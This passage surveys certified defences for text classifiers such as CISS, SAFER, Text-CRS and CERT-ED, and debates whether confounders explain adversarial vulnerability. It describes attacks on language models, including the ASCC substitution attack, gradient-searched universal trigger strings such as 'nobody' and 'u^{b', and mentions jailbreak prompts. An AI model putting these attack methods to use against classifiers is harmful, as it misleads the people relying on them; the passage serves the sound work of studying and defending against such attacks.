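The swaps that Jia and colleagues allowed give a typical IMDB review about 10³¹ versions. That is too many to check one by one, so they used interval bounds. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. If the first number is 0.2 for "film", 0.5 for "movie" and 0.1 for "picture", it lies between 0.1 and 0.5 whichever of the three the attacker picks. The method computes such a range for every number in the input, then uses those ranges to compute a range for each result in the next layer, and so on through the network.

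The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose a word's first two numbers are both 0.1 or both 0.5, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval method treats the two numbers as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't obtain usable bounds for BERT this way. CISS applies interval bounds only to its shallow encoder and relies on smoothing for the rest.

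If the i-th number in the encoder's output is sᵢ, with a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ, no combination of allowed swaps can move s(x) further than

R̂ = √(Σ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)²).

CISS certifies the prediction if R̂ is no larger than R. Suppose the encoder's output has three numbers, which swaps can change by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2. Then R̂ is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3, slightly more than the R of 1.28 in the earlier example, so CISS can't certify the review. If 92% of the noisy copies were positive instead of 90%, R would be 1.41 and CISS could certify the review.

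CISS has to estimate these shares, so it classifies 30,000 noisy copies and uses a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. An observed share of 92% gives a limit of about 91.5% and a radius of 1.37, which is still enough. A review without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the interval bounds may be too wide.

### Training for a certificate

Zhao and colleagues train the encoder, decoder and BERT together to minimise

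L = L_cls + γ × max(0, R̂ − R + m).

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss on noisy copies. The second term, weighted by γ, penalises the model whenever R exceeds R̂ by less than a margin m. This term encourages the encoder to give similar outputs for neighbouring words, and the rest of the model to give consistent answers under noise. They set σ and m to 1 and γ to 4.

The second term is essential. On IMDB, CISS certified correct predictions for 75.3% of reviews when γ was 4, but only 48.1% when γ was 0.25 (both with fewer noisy copies than in the main tests). Both runs used the same Gaussian noise, so averaging over noise alone doesn't produce strong guarantees.

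### Results on Yelp and IMDB

Certified accuracy is the share of test reviews that a method both labels correctly and certifies. Zhao and colleagues compared CISS with a convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained using interval bounds, and with SAFER, an earlier method that averages predictions over random synonym swaps instead of Gaussian noise. All three had to withstand any number of swaps from the same table.

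They also tested the defences with ASCC, the attack from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) that had reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 5.68%. ASCC represents each word as a weighted mixture of its allowed substitutes and adjusts the weights to increase the classifier's loss. A penalty pushes each mixture towards a single real word, and the attack then converts the mixtures into words. Another test combined word substitutions with paraphrases that changed the grammatical structure, and a third combined them with repeated, swapped and deleted words. The table shows accuracy in percent.

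| Test | Dataset | Interval bounds | SAFER | CISS | Plain BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified against swaps | Yelp | 83.81 | 80.63 | 90.58 | not reported |
| Certified against swaps | IMDB | 68.60 | 69.20 | 76.45 | not reported |
| ASCC attack | Yelp | 84.45 | 80.63 | 91.72 | 50.09 |
| ASCC attack | IMDB | 74.80 | 69.20 | 78.29 | 5.68 |
| Swaps and paraphrases | Yelp | 73.7 | 67.1 | 80.7 | not reported |
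| Swaps and paraphrases | IMDB | 67.7 | 66.4 | 74.4 | not reported |
| Swaps and other edits | Yelp | 75.3 | 69.0 | 83.1 | not reported |
| Swaps and other edits | IMDB | 67.1 | 66.2 | 74.3 | not reported |

CISS's true accuracy against the worst allowed swaps on IMDB should lie between about 76%, its certified accuracy, and 78%, its accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit because a better attack might succeed more often. This narrow range also makes it less of a concern that two of the CISS researchers, Xinshuai Dong and Anh Tuan Luu, helped create ASCC.

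The comparison with the other methods is less certain. SAFER's figures under attack are identical to its certified figures on both datasets, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the researchers reused the certified figures, the table understates how well SAFER withstands the attack.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, retested SAFER and CISS with SAFER's synonym sets. Depending on the amount of noise, certified accuracy on IMDB ranged from 75.8% to 86.4% for SAFER and from 82.4% to 84.8% for CISS. On datasets of news topics and Amazon reviews, SAFER did better at every noise level. CISS's lead over SAFER therefore seems to depend on the dataset, the substitution table and the amount of noise.

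### Is the noise a confounder?

For a confounder n with a continuous range of values, the formula for back-door adjustment becomes

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn.

A smoothed classifier computes an average of the same form. Zhao and colleagues use the model's output for label y, f_y(s(x) + n), in place of p(y | x, n) and the Gaussian in place of p(n). If both substitutions were accurate, the average would equal p(y | do(x)).

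CISS's Gaussian noise isn't based on any measurement of style, whereas Landeiro and Culotta estimated the confounder's distribution, p(z), from their training texts. CISS generates the noise independently of both the review and its label, so the noise can't be the confounder behind the original correlation.

The amount of noise also hardly affects certified accuracy, which stayed between 90.14% and 90.47% on Yelp as σ rose from 0.5 to 4. Zhao and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the encoder adapts to the noise and nobody has to tune σ. But if the Gaussian described how style varies among reviewers, the reviews would determine the right σ, and making it eight times as large should change the certified accuracy.

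The archive of 1,000 film reviews shows that noise can weaken a spurious cue without eliminating its effect on the prediction. Suppose an encoder's only output is 1 for jargon and 0 for plain style. Without noise, the best possible classifier gives a review with jargon a 69% chance of being negative and a plain one a 40% chance. Adding noise with σ = 1 during both training and prediction changes the average chances to about 55% and 49%. Adjusting for the reviewer's profession instead gives 51% for both.

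If the encoder instead outputs 5 for jargon and 0 for plain style, the same noise barely hides the difference, and the gap returns to about 28 percentage points. The loss on R̂ penalises this large difference only when a swap in the table can turn one style into the other. Noise affects content in the same way as style, so noise alone does not tend to remove style and keep meaning.

Another difficulty is that if n is the amount of jargon, the text already determines n in p(y | x, n). No plain review has exactly the same words as a jargon-heavy one, so we can't learn from the data what label such a review would have. The formula makes more sense if n is the reviewer's profession, because a professional and an amateur could in principle write the same words. But Gaussian noise in an encoder's output doesn't represent a profession either.

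The certificate still holds, because its proof relies only on the smoothing theorem and the condition that R̂ is no larger than R. The proof would also work if selection had produced the link between jargon and verdicts, or if there were no spurious correlation. Even a classifier that called every review negative would never change its prediction. High certified accuracy is therefore good evidence that CISS withstands the listed swaps, but not that a confounder caused the original weakness or that CISS removed one.

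### Would the certificate cover added jargon?

The certificate covers only one-for-one word replacements, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds a technical term to a review. It covers replacing an existing word with jargon only if the table lists the two as neighbours. Jia and colleagues report that 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary have no neighbours. They don't say which words, but many specialised film terms could well be among them.

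Making the table much larger would create other problems. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, which would guarantee robustness to every listed swap. But grouping each word with its neighbours, and then with their neighbours in turn, put 19,122 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that couldn't tell these words apart would be of little use for film reviews.

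Zhao and colleagues' best reply is that CISS also outperformed the other methods on paraphrases and edits it hadn't seen in training. A plausible reason is that the smoothed prediction stays the same for any text whose encoding lies within R of s(x), including texts that the table doesn't allow. A paraphrase encoded close to the original should therefore get the same label. But nobody can list all possible paraphrases in advance, so this protection isn't guaranteed in general.

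The results give weaker support to the causal reading. According to Zhao and colleagues' caption, the combined tests measure certified accuracy against word swaps on texts with sentence-level changes. Paraphrasing lowered certified accuracy from its level under swaps alone by 9.9 points for CISS and 10.1 for the interval-bound network on Yelp, and by 2.1 and 0.9 points on IMDB. The interval-bound network uses no Gaussian noise, yet its accuracy fell about as much as CISS's on Yelp and less on IMDB. CISS's lead after paraphrasing therefore mostly reflects the lead it already had.

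In the main text, these results are called empirical robustness instead. On IMDB, accuracy under paraphrasing was 3.9 points lower than under ASCC for CISS and 7.1 points lower for the interval-bound network. On Yelp, it was about 11 points lower for both. This suggests that CISS did somewhat better, but only on IMDB.

Zhang and colleagues report a harsher result. They tested the defended models on texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT, and the table shows the percentages classified correctly. For the synonym swaps, a correct prediction counted only if it also had a certificate.

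| Attack | CISS, news topics | CISS, Amazon | CISS, IMDB | SAFER, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | 71.4 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 83.8 |
| Reordered words | 83.8 | 88.0 | 24.8 | 80.2 |
| Inserted synonyms | 74.6 | 67.8 | 31.6 | 76.8 |
| Words inserted by a language model | 74.0 | 70.4 | 33.0 | 77.0 |
| Deleted words | 59.0 | 74.0 | 29.8 | 70.6 |

On IMDB, CISS was less accurate than random guessing between the two labels. Changes in the texts' meaning can't explain this, because SAFER did well on the same attacks. CISS may have kept many of BERT's weaknesses on this dataset, but the gap between IMDB and the other datasets is so large that a problem with the training run is also possible. Zhang and colleagues, who ran these tests, were evaluating a competitor to their own method. But even on the other two datasets, CISS had no consistent advantage over SAFER, so its protection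 against unseen attacks isn't well established.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

Later methods cover more kinds of edits. Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, uses different noise to certify against each of four types of edit. For reordering, it shuffles word positions, and for deletion, it blanks out random words. For insertion, it shuffles positions and adds Gaussian noise to the words' numerical representations. For synonym swaps, it replaces words with random synonyms, favoring closer ones. With BERT on IMDB, its best certified accuracy for each type of edit was between 89.6% and 92.4%.

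Those percentages are a poor measure of how many words an attacker may insert or delete. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) shows that Text-CRS can't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words. Text-CRS measures the total distance that words move. Deleting the first word of a 200-word review moves the other 199 words forward one place each and moves the empty slot 199 places to the end, for a total of 398. The method can never certify a total of more than 200 for a text of that length.

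Huang, Marchant and colleagues' own method, CERT-ED, also uses random noise, but the noise consists of deleted words. It removes each word with a fixed probability p_del, classifies what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. If an attacker has changed r words, there is a chance of p_delʳ that the random deletions remove all of them. The remaining text is then one that the original could also have produced. If p_A and p_B are again the shares of the two most common labels, the prediction survives any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to

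r = log(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2) / log(p_del),

rounded down to a whole number of words.

If CERT-ED deletes 90% of the words, and the classifier gives 95% of the shortened texts one label and 5% the other, r is 5.7, so the guarantee covers five edits. It would cover only six even if all the shortened texts got the same label. Deleting more words can extend the guarantee, but it leaves the classifier with less text to work with.

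On IMDB, where reviews average 231 words, CERT-ED with 90% deletion guaranteed robustness to a median of two edits. Its ordinary accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% for the same model, RoBERTa, without smoothing. With 99% deletion, the median rose to six edits but accuracy fell to 68.0%. Spam detection was easier, with 95% deletion giving a median of ten edits and an accuracy of 97.8%, almost the same as without smoothing.

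CERT-ED's certificate would cover an attack that adds two pieces of jargon to a typical IMDB review, but CISS's wouldn't. However, CERT-ED's certificate covers every possible edit of that size, including edits that change the correct label. If adding "not" reverses a short review's meaning, a classifier certified against one insertion must still give it the old label, which is now wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas signs of fake news are usually spread across an article. CISS largely avoids this problem because its table is meant to include only words with similar meanings.

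*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. If it is set to keep about 23 words on average, it deletes 90% of a 230-word review and 95% of a 460-word one. Across four datasets, this increased the average number of guaranteed edits by more than 50% compared with earlier methods, with at most a small loss of ordinary accuracy. The researchers note that counting edits is only a substitute for measuring whether the meaning has changed. Rewriting a review in a professional critic's style might change a hundred words without changing the verdict, but CERT-ED typically guarantees robustness to only two edits on IMDB.

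Robustness can also be guaranteed without random noise. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how much each edit can change a convolutional network's output. Their method computes a certificate in a single pass through the network, without sampling. On AG News, it certified correct predictions for 38.8% of articles against one edit and 13.9% against two.

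### Can larger language models have certificates?

Randomized smoothing works in principle with a model of any size, but it needs many predictions for each text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says it usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which it calls impractical for large models that handle images and text. The paper estimates how much protection fewer samples can provide, but its certificates cover only changes to images.

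Fewer samples may be enough for some purposes. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of noisy copies from 30,000 to 300 and the confidence level from 99.9% to 95%, certified accuracy on IMDB fell only from 76.45% to 75.25%. But 300 predictions per review would still take a lot of computation with a large model. CISS also needs its own encoder and decoder, trained together with the classifier, so a developer can't simply add it to a model available only through an online service.

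Methods that change the words themselves are easier to combine with such models. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies classifications by large language models against changes to a few words. It randomly masks some words, replaces them with similar ones and takes the most common answer. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) defends against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by randomly removing parts of the prompt. It always keeps the prompt's structural parts, so the model can process them once and reuse the result for every sample. When the vote is too close, the method gives no answer.

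These methods reduce the cost, but their guarantees still cover only a limited number or kind of word changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also derives limits on what certificates for text can guarantee, under an explicit model of which information is critical. In a film review, the critical information might be a single "not", while most of the professional vocabulary could change without affecting the verdict. Certifying robustness to style would require defining which rewrites preserve the verdict, and counting changed words doesn't do that.

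## Do confounders explain adversarial vulnerability in general?

A film reviewer's profession can explain why added jargon fools a classifier. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) make a much broader claim, that adversarial vulnerability comes from neural networks' excessive focus on spurious correlations between labels and style. Their argument is about image classifiers, where an adversarial example is usually a picture with changes too small for people to notice.

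The evidence shows only that spurious correlations explain some adversarial examples. Others arise without them, and a spurious correlation doesn't have to come from a confounder. Most of the experiments used images rather than text, so they apply to text classifiers only by analogy.

### Patterns that people don't notice

The best-known support for the broad claim is Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). With labels y of +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f correlates with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation with small permitted changes to the inputs. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

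To show that networks learn such features, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a random new class for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on them classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify ordinary photographs.

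Faint traces of robust features in the altered images may explain part of the effect. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that they could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Such leakage can't easily explain the result of a second version of the experiment, in which every photograph of a dog, for example, was labeled "frog". A network that relied on the visible features would have learned the wrong labels, but the new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

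These patterns are spurious cues, but they may not involve a confounder. Suppose cats' fur has a fine texture that people overlook. The cat produces the texture, so it would indicate a cat wherever someone took the photograph, and adjusting for the photographer or the place would not remove the correlation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports this view. In its experiments, a classifier that could learn only from non-robust features did far better than chance on images where only robust features were useful, which suggests that the two kinds of feature are closely entangled.

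### Trigger words in text

For text, the clearest evidence comes from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). A universal trigger is a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen output when attached to any input. The search for one starts with filler such as "the the the", then uses gradients to find replacements that make the chosen output more likely across a batch of texts.

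In SNLI's sentence pairs, placing "nobody" before the second sentence reduced three models' accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less. The search found ten words that pushed predictions towards "contradiction", and all ten were among the 3% of SNLI's words most strongly associated with that label. Wallace and colleagues also found triggers without the search, by inserting the words most associated with contradictions. One model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 1.45% with "tv" and 2.26% with "no". The result for "tv" is more convincing because "no" and "nobody" can change a sentence's meaning.

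Triggers rarely pushed predictions towards "entailment". The researchers suspect that the main cue for that label is word overlap between the two sentences, which a fixed word can't increase. The attack's success therefore seems to depend on whether the dataset contains a cue that the attacker can add.

This is good evidence that a spurious correlation can make a text classifier vulnerable, but the correlation probably didn't come from a confounder. As with MNLI, people wrote SNLI's second sentences to fit a given label, so the label directly influenced their choice of words.

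One way to test whether confounders cause adversarial vulnerability is to remove a known correlation from training and measure whether attacks then succeed less often. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) comes close to this test by penalising a model during training for relying too much on words that mostly occur with one label. This improved performance on adversarial data and maintained it on ordinary data. The result doesn't show that a new attack on the retrained model would fail more often, because the attacker could look for a different weakness.

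### Causal graphs that contradict one another

Causal accounts of adversarial examples disagree about what links style to the label. In *CausalAdv*, content C and style S both influence the image X, and only content influences the label Y, so the graph is S → X ← C → Y. Style and content are independent, and there is no confounder between style and the label. The image is a collider, so style becomes associated with the label only once the image is given.

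For example, suppose half of all film reviewers always write short reviews, while the rest do so only when they dislike a film. Both groups dislike half of the films they see. Two thirds of the short reviews are then negative, including half of those by habitually brief reviewers and all of those by the others. Knowing a reviewer's habit helps to interpret the length of a review, so a good classifier should use it, even though the habit alone is useless for predicting the verdict. Jargon in the film archive, by contrast, helps to predict the verdict even by itself.

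Zhang and colleagues say that networks can perform well by fitting the association between style and label even if they discard the content. But in their graph, style and label are independent when nothing else is known, so a network that discards the content has no such association to fit.

Their argument that this association is the origin of the vulnerability has another gap. They write the probability of a label as an average over styles,

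P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) P(Y | X, s),

and compare it with the same expression for attacked images. If the two differ, at least one of the factors on the right must have changed. They assume that an attacker can't change the style much, since the changes have to be imperceptible, so the difference must lie in P(Y | X, s). But the equation is true of any variable s. If s were the day of the week on which someone took the photograph, an attack would leave that unchanged too, and the same reasoning would blame an association between labels and weekdays.

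Zhao and colleagues assume the opposite, that the attacker changes the style. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses a third graph, in which style is a common cause of the image and the prediction (X ← S → Y), as it is of the text and label in Zhao and colleagues' graph. The direct arrow from style to prediction is hard to interpret literally, because the network's only input is the image, so style can influence the prediction only through the image.

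Both image defences improved robustness in their own tests. CausalAdv adds a style term to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a standard attack from 51.9% to 54.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 83.6% to 80.4%. Hua and colleagues added a causal term to a different defence and raised accuracy on attacked images of handwritten digits from 41.8% to 53.7%. The two defences rest on incompatible graphs, so better robustness is weak evidence for either graph. CISS's certificates are likewise weak evidence that it removes a confounder.

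### Attacks that need no correlation in the data

Some attacks use strings that almost nobody would write. Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that builds its representation of each word from characters. Placing "u^{b" before positive film reviews lowered accuracy on them from 89.1% to 51.5%, and placing "m&s~" before negative ones lowered it from 90.1% to 52.2%. These strings are very unlikely to have correlated with labels in the training data. A learned correlation might still contribute indirectly if the model represents the string much like a real word that does correlate with a label.

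Misspellings can also cause errors without a misleading cue, because they can keep a classifier from recognising a word it needs. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recounts how the HotFlip attack showed that changing a few characters can be enough to alter a prediction. This weakness can combine with confounders. Jargon alone flips only reviews whose content is ambiguous, but misspelling "wonderful" could make a clearly positive review ambiguous enough for jargon to flip it.

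The most direct evidence against the broad claim comes from work on images. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still answered correctly. These images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

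Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with deliberately wrong labels. A network trained on images from the ordinary attack classified 23.7% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on images from the new attack, which had learned the wrong labels. The new attack's alterations therefore contained no useful patterns from the target class and exploited peculiarities of one network.

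Nakkiran also produced the vulnerability in a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. An ideal classifier could withstand a change of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all of them, including those with wrong labels. Changing pixels by 0.01 then flipped its prediction for almost every test image. The network was robust early in training, before it began to fit the wrong labels.

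Ilyas and colleagues accepted these findings. They replied that they had never meant useful features were the only cause, and their original paper had allowed for others. CausalAdv presents their experiment as consistent with its own account, but the experiment only supports calling these features "a cause" of adversarial vulnerability, not "the origin" of it.

Other explanations involve the number of inputs and the shape of the function a network learns. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. If a classifier adds them up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing each number by 0.03 in the worst direction moves the total by about 0.92, although no single change is noticeable. Limited data can have a similar effect in text. By coincidence, thousands of harmless words will be slightly more common with one label in the training set, and an attacker can add many that favour the same label. More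 data of the same kind would shrink the weights the classifier gives these words, but not the weight it gives jargon, because the confounder would still be there.

### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many adversarial images exploit patterns in the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output on each image before and after the attack. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changed the copies' output, so it exploited a quirk of the attacked network. A score of 1 means that the copies' output differed as much between the two versions of the image as it does between ordinary images from the two classes.

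On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 steps out of 255. That share fell to 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8. Quirks therefore matter most when the changes are very small, while stronger attacks almost always exploit patterns that the copies have also learned.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards solutions where small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss. At 3 steps, it reduced the share of quirks to 16.2%, but it did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate the shared patterns. Adversarial training made that change about four times as large.

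The measure assumes that copies of a network learn the same patterns. If only one copy had learned a real regularity in the data, an attack on it would count as a quirk. Crawford and colleagues also think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Nothing comparable is available for text, but Wallace and colleagues' SNLI triggers also fooled a model not used in the search, as one would expect if the models had learned the same cues.

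### Does resisting attacks reduce reliance on spurious cues?

If spurious correlations were the origin of adversarial vulnerability, one would expect adversarial training to make a model rely on them less. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can do the reverse. They studied a linear model with core features, which determine the output, and spurious ones, which only correlate with the core features. If θ is the list of the model's weights, σ² its ordinary average squared error and ε the size of change the attacker may make, the average squared error under the worst attack is

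c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The term ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights, and how it does so depends on the limit on the attacker.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 makes the same ordinary predictions as a model that gives each feature a weight of 0.5. When the attacker can move the input only a limited total distance (an ℓ₂ limit), the relevant ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. Using the spurious feature therefore makes the model harder to attack, because the attacker has to split the limited distance between both features.

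If the limit applies to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ limit), ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 in both cases. The spurious feature then helps only if it has a larger scale. If its values were three times as large, a weight of one third would be enough, and adversarial training would favour it.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that these classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, especially after training with ℓ₂ attacks. A spurious correlation could even improve accuracy under attack if it still held in the test images. The researchers call the claim that vulnerability is rooted in spurious correlations "incomplete". They acknowledge, however, that earlier claims may concern features too subtle for people to see, whereas backgrounds are plainly visible.

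Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a classifier, used it to attack the training data, trained a second classifier on the result, and tested it on data where the spurious correlation no longer held. With small ℓ∞ changes, the second classifier did better than the first when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it did better only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. Otherwise the trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues describe remained. ℓ₂ changes did not consistently help.

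A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label. The spurious feature also has a strength of 1 but points toward the correct label only 60% of the time, so it averages 0.2. An attack that moves both features by 0.01 removes 1% of the core feature's average and 5% of the spurious feature's, which makes the spurious feature less useful for classification, relative to the core feature. If the spurious feature instead has a strength of 3 and points toward the correct label 95% of the time, it averages 2.7 and loses only 0.4%, less than the core feature loses.

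The analysis and experiments used only synthetic data, and the researchers note that it is hard to measure how clearly real features separate the classes. The results were similar when they attacked the data again at every training step, as ordinary adversarial training does.

For text, both studies suggest that the effect depends on which features the training attacks can change. SheepDog's training articles vary in style but keep their labels, so relying on style doesn't help the detector. Synonym swaps, however, barely change sentence length and structure. By Moayeri and colleagues' reasoning, a classifier trained against such swaps might rely more on those cues, which might make it easier to fool by rewriting whole sentences.
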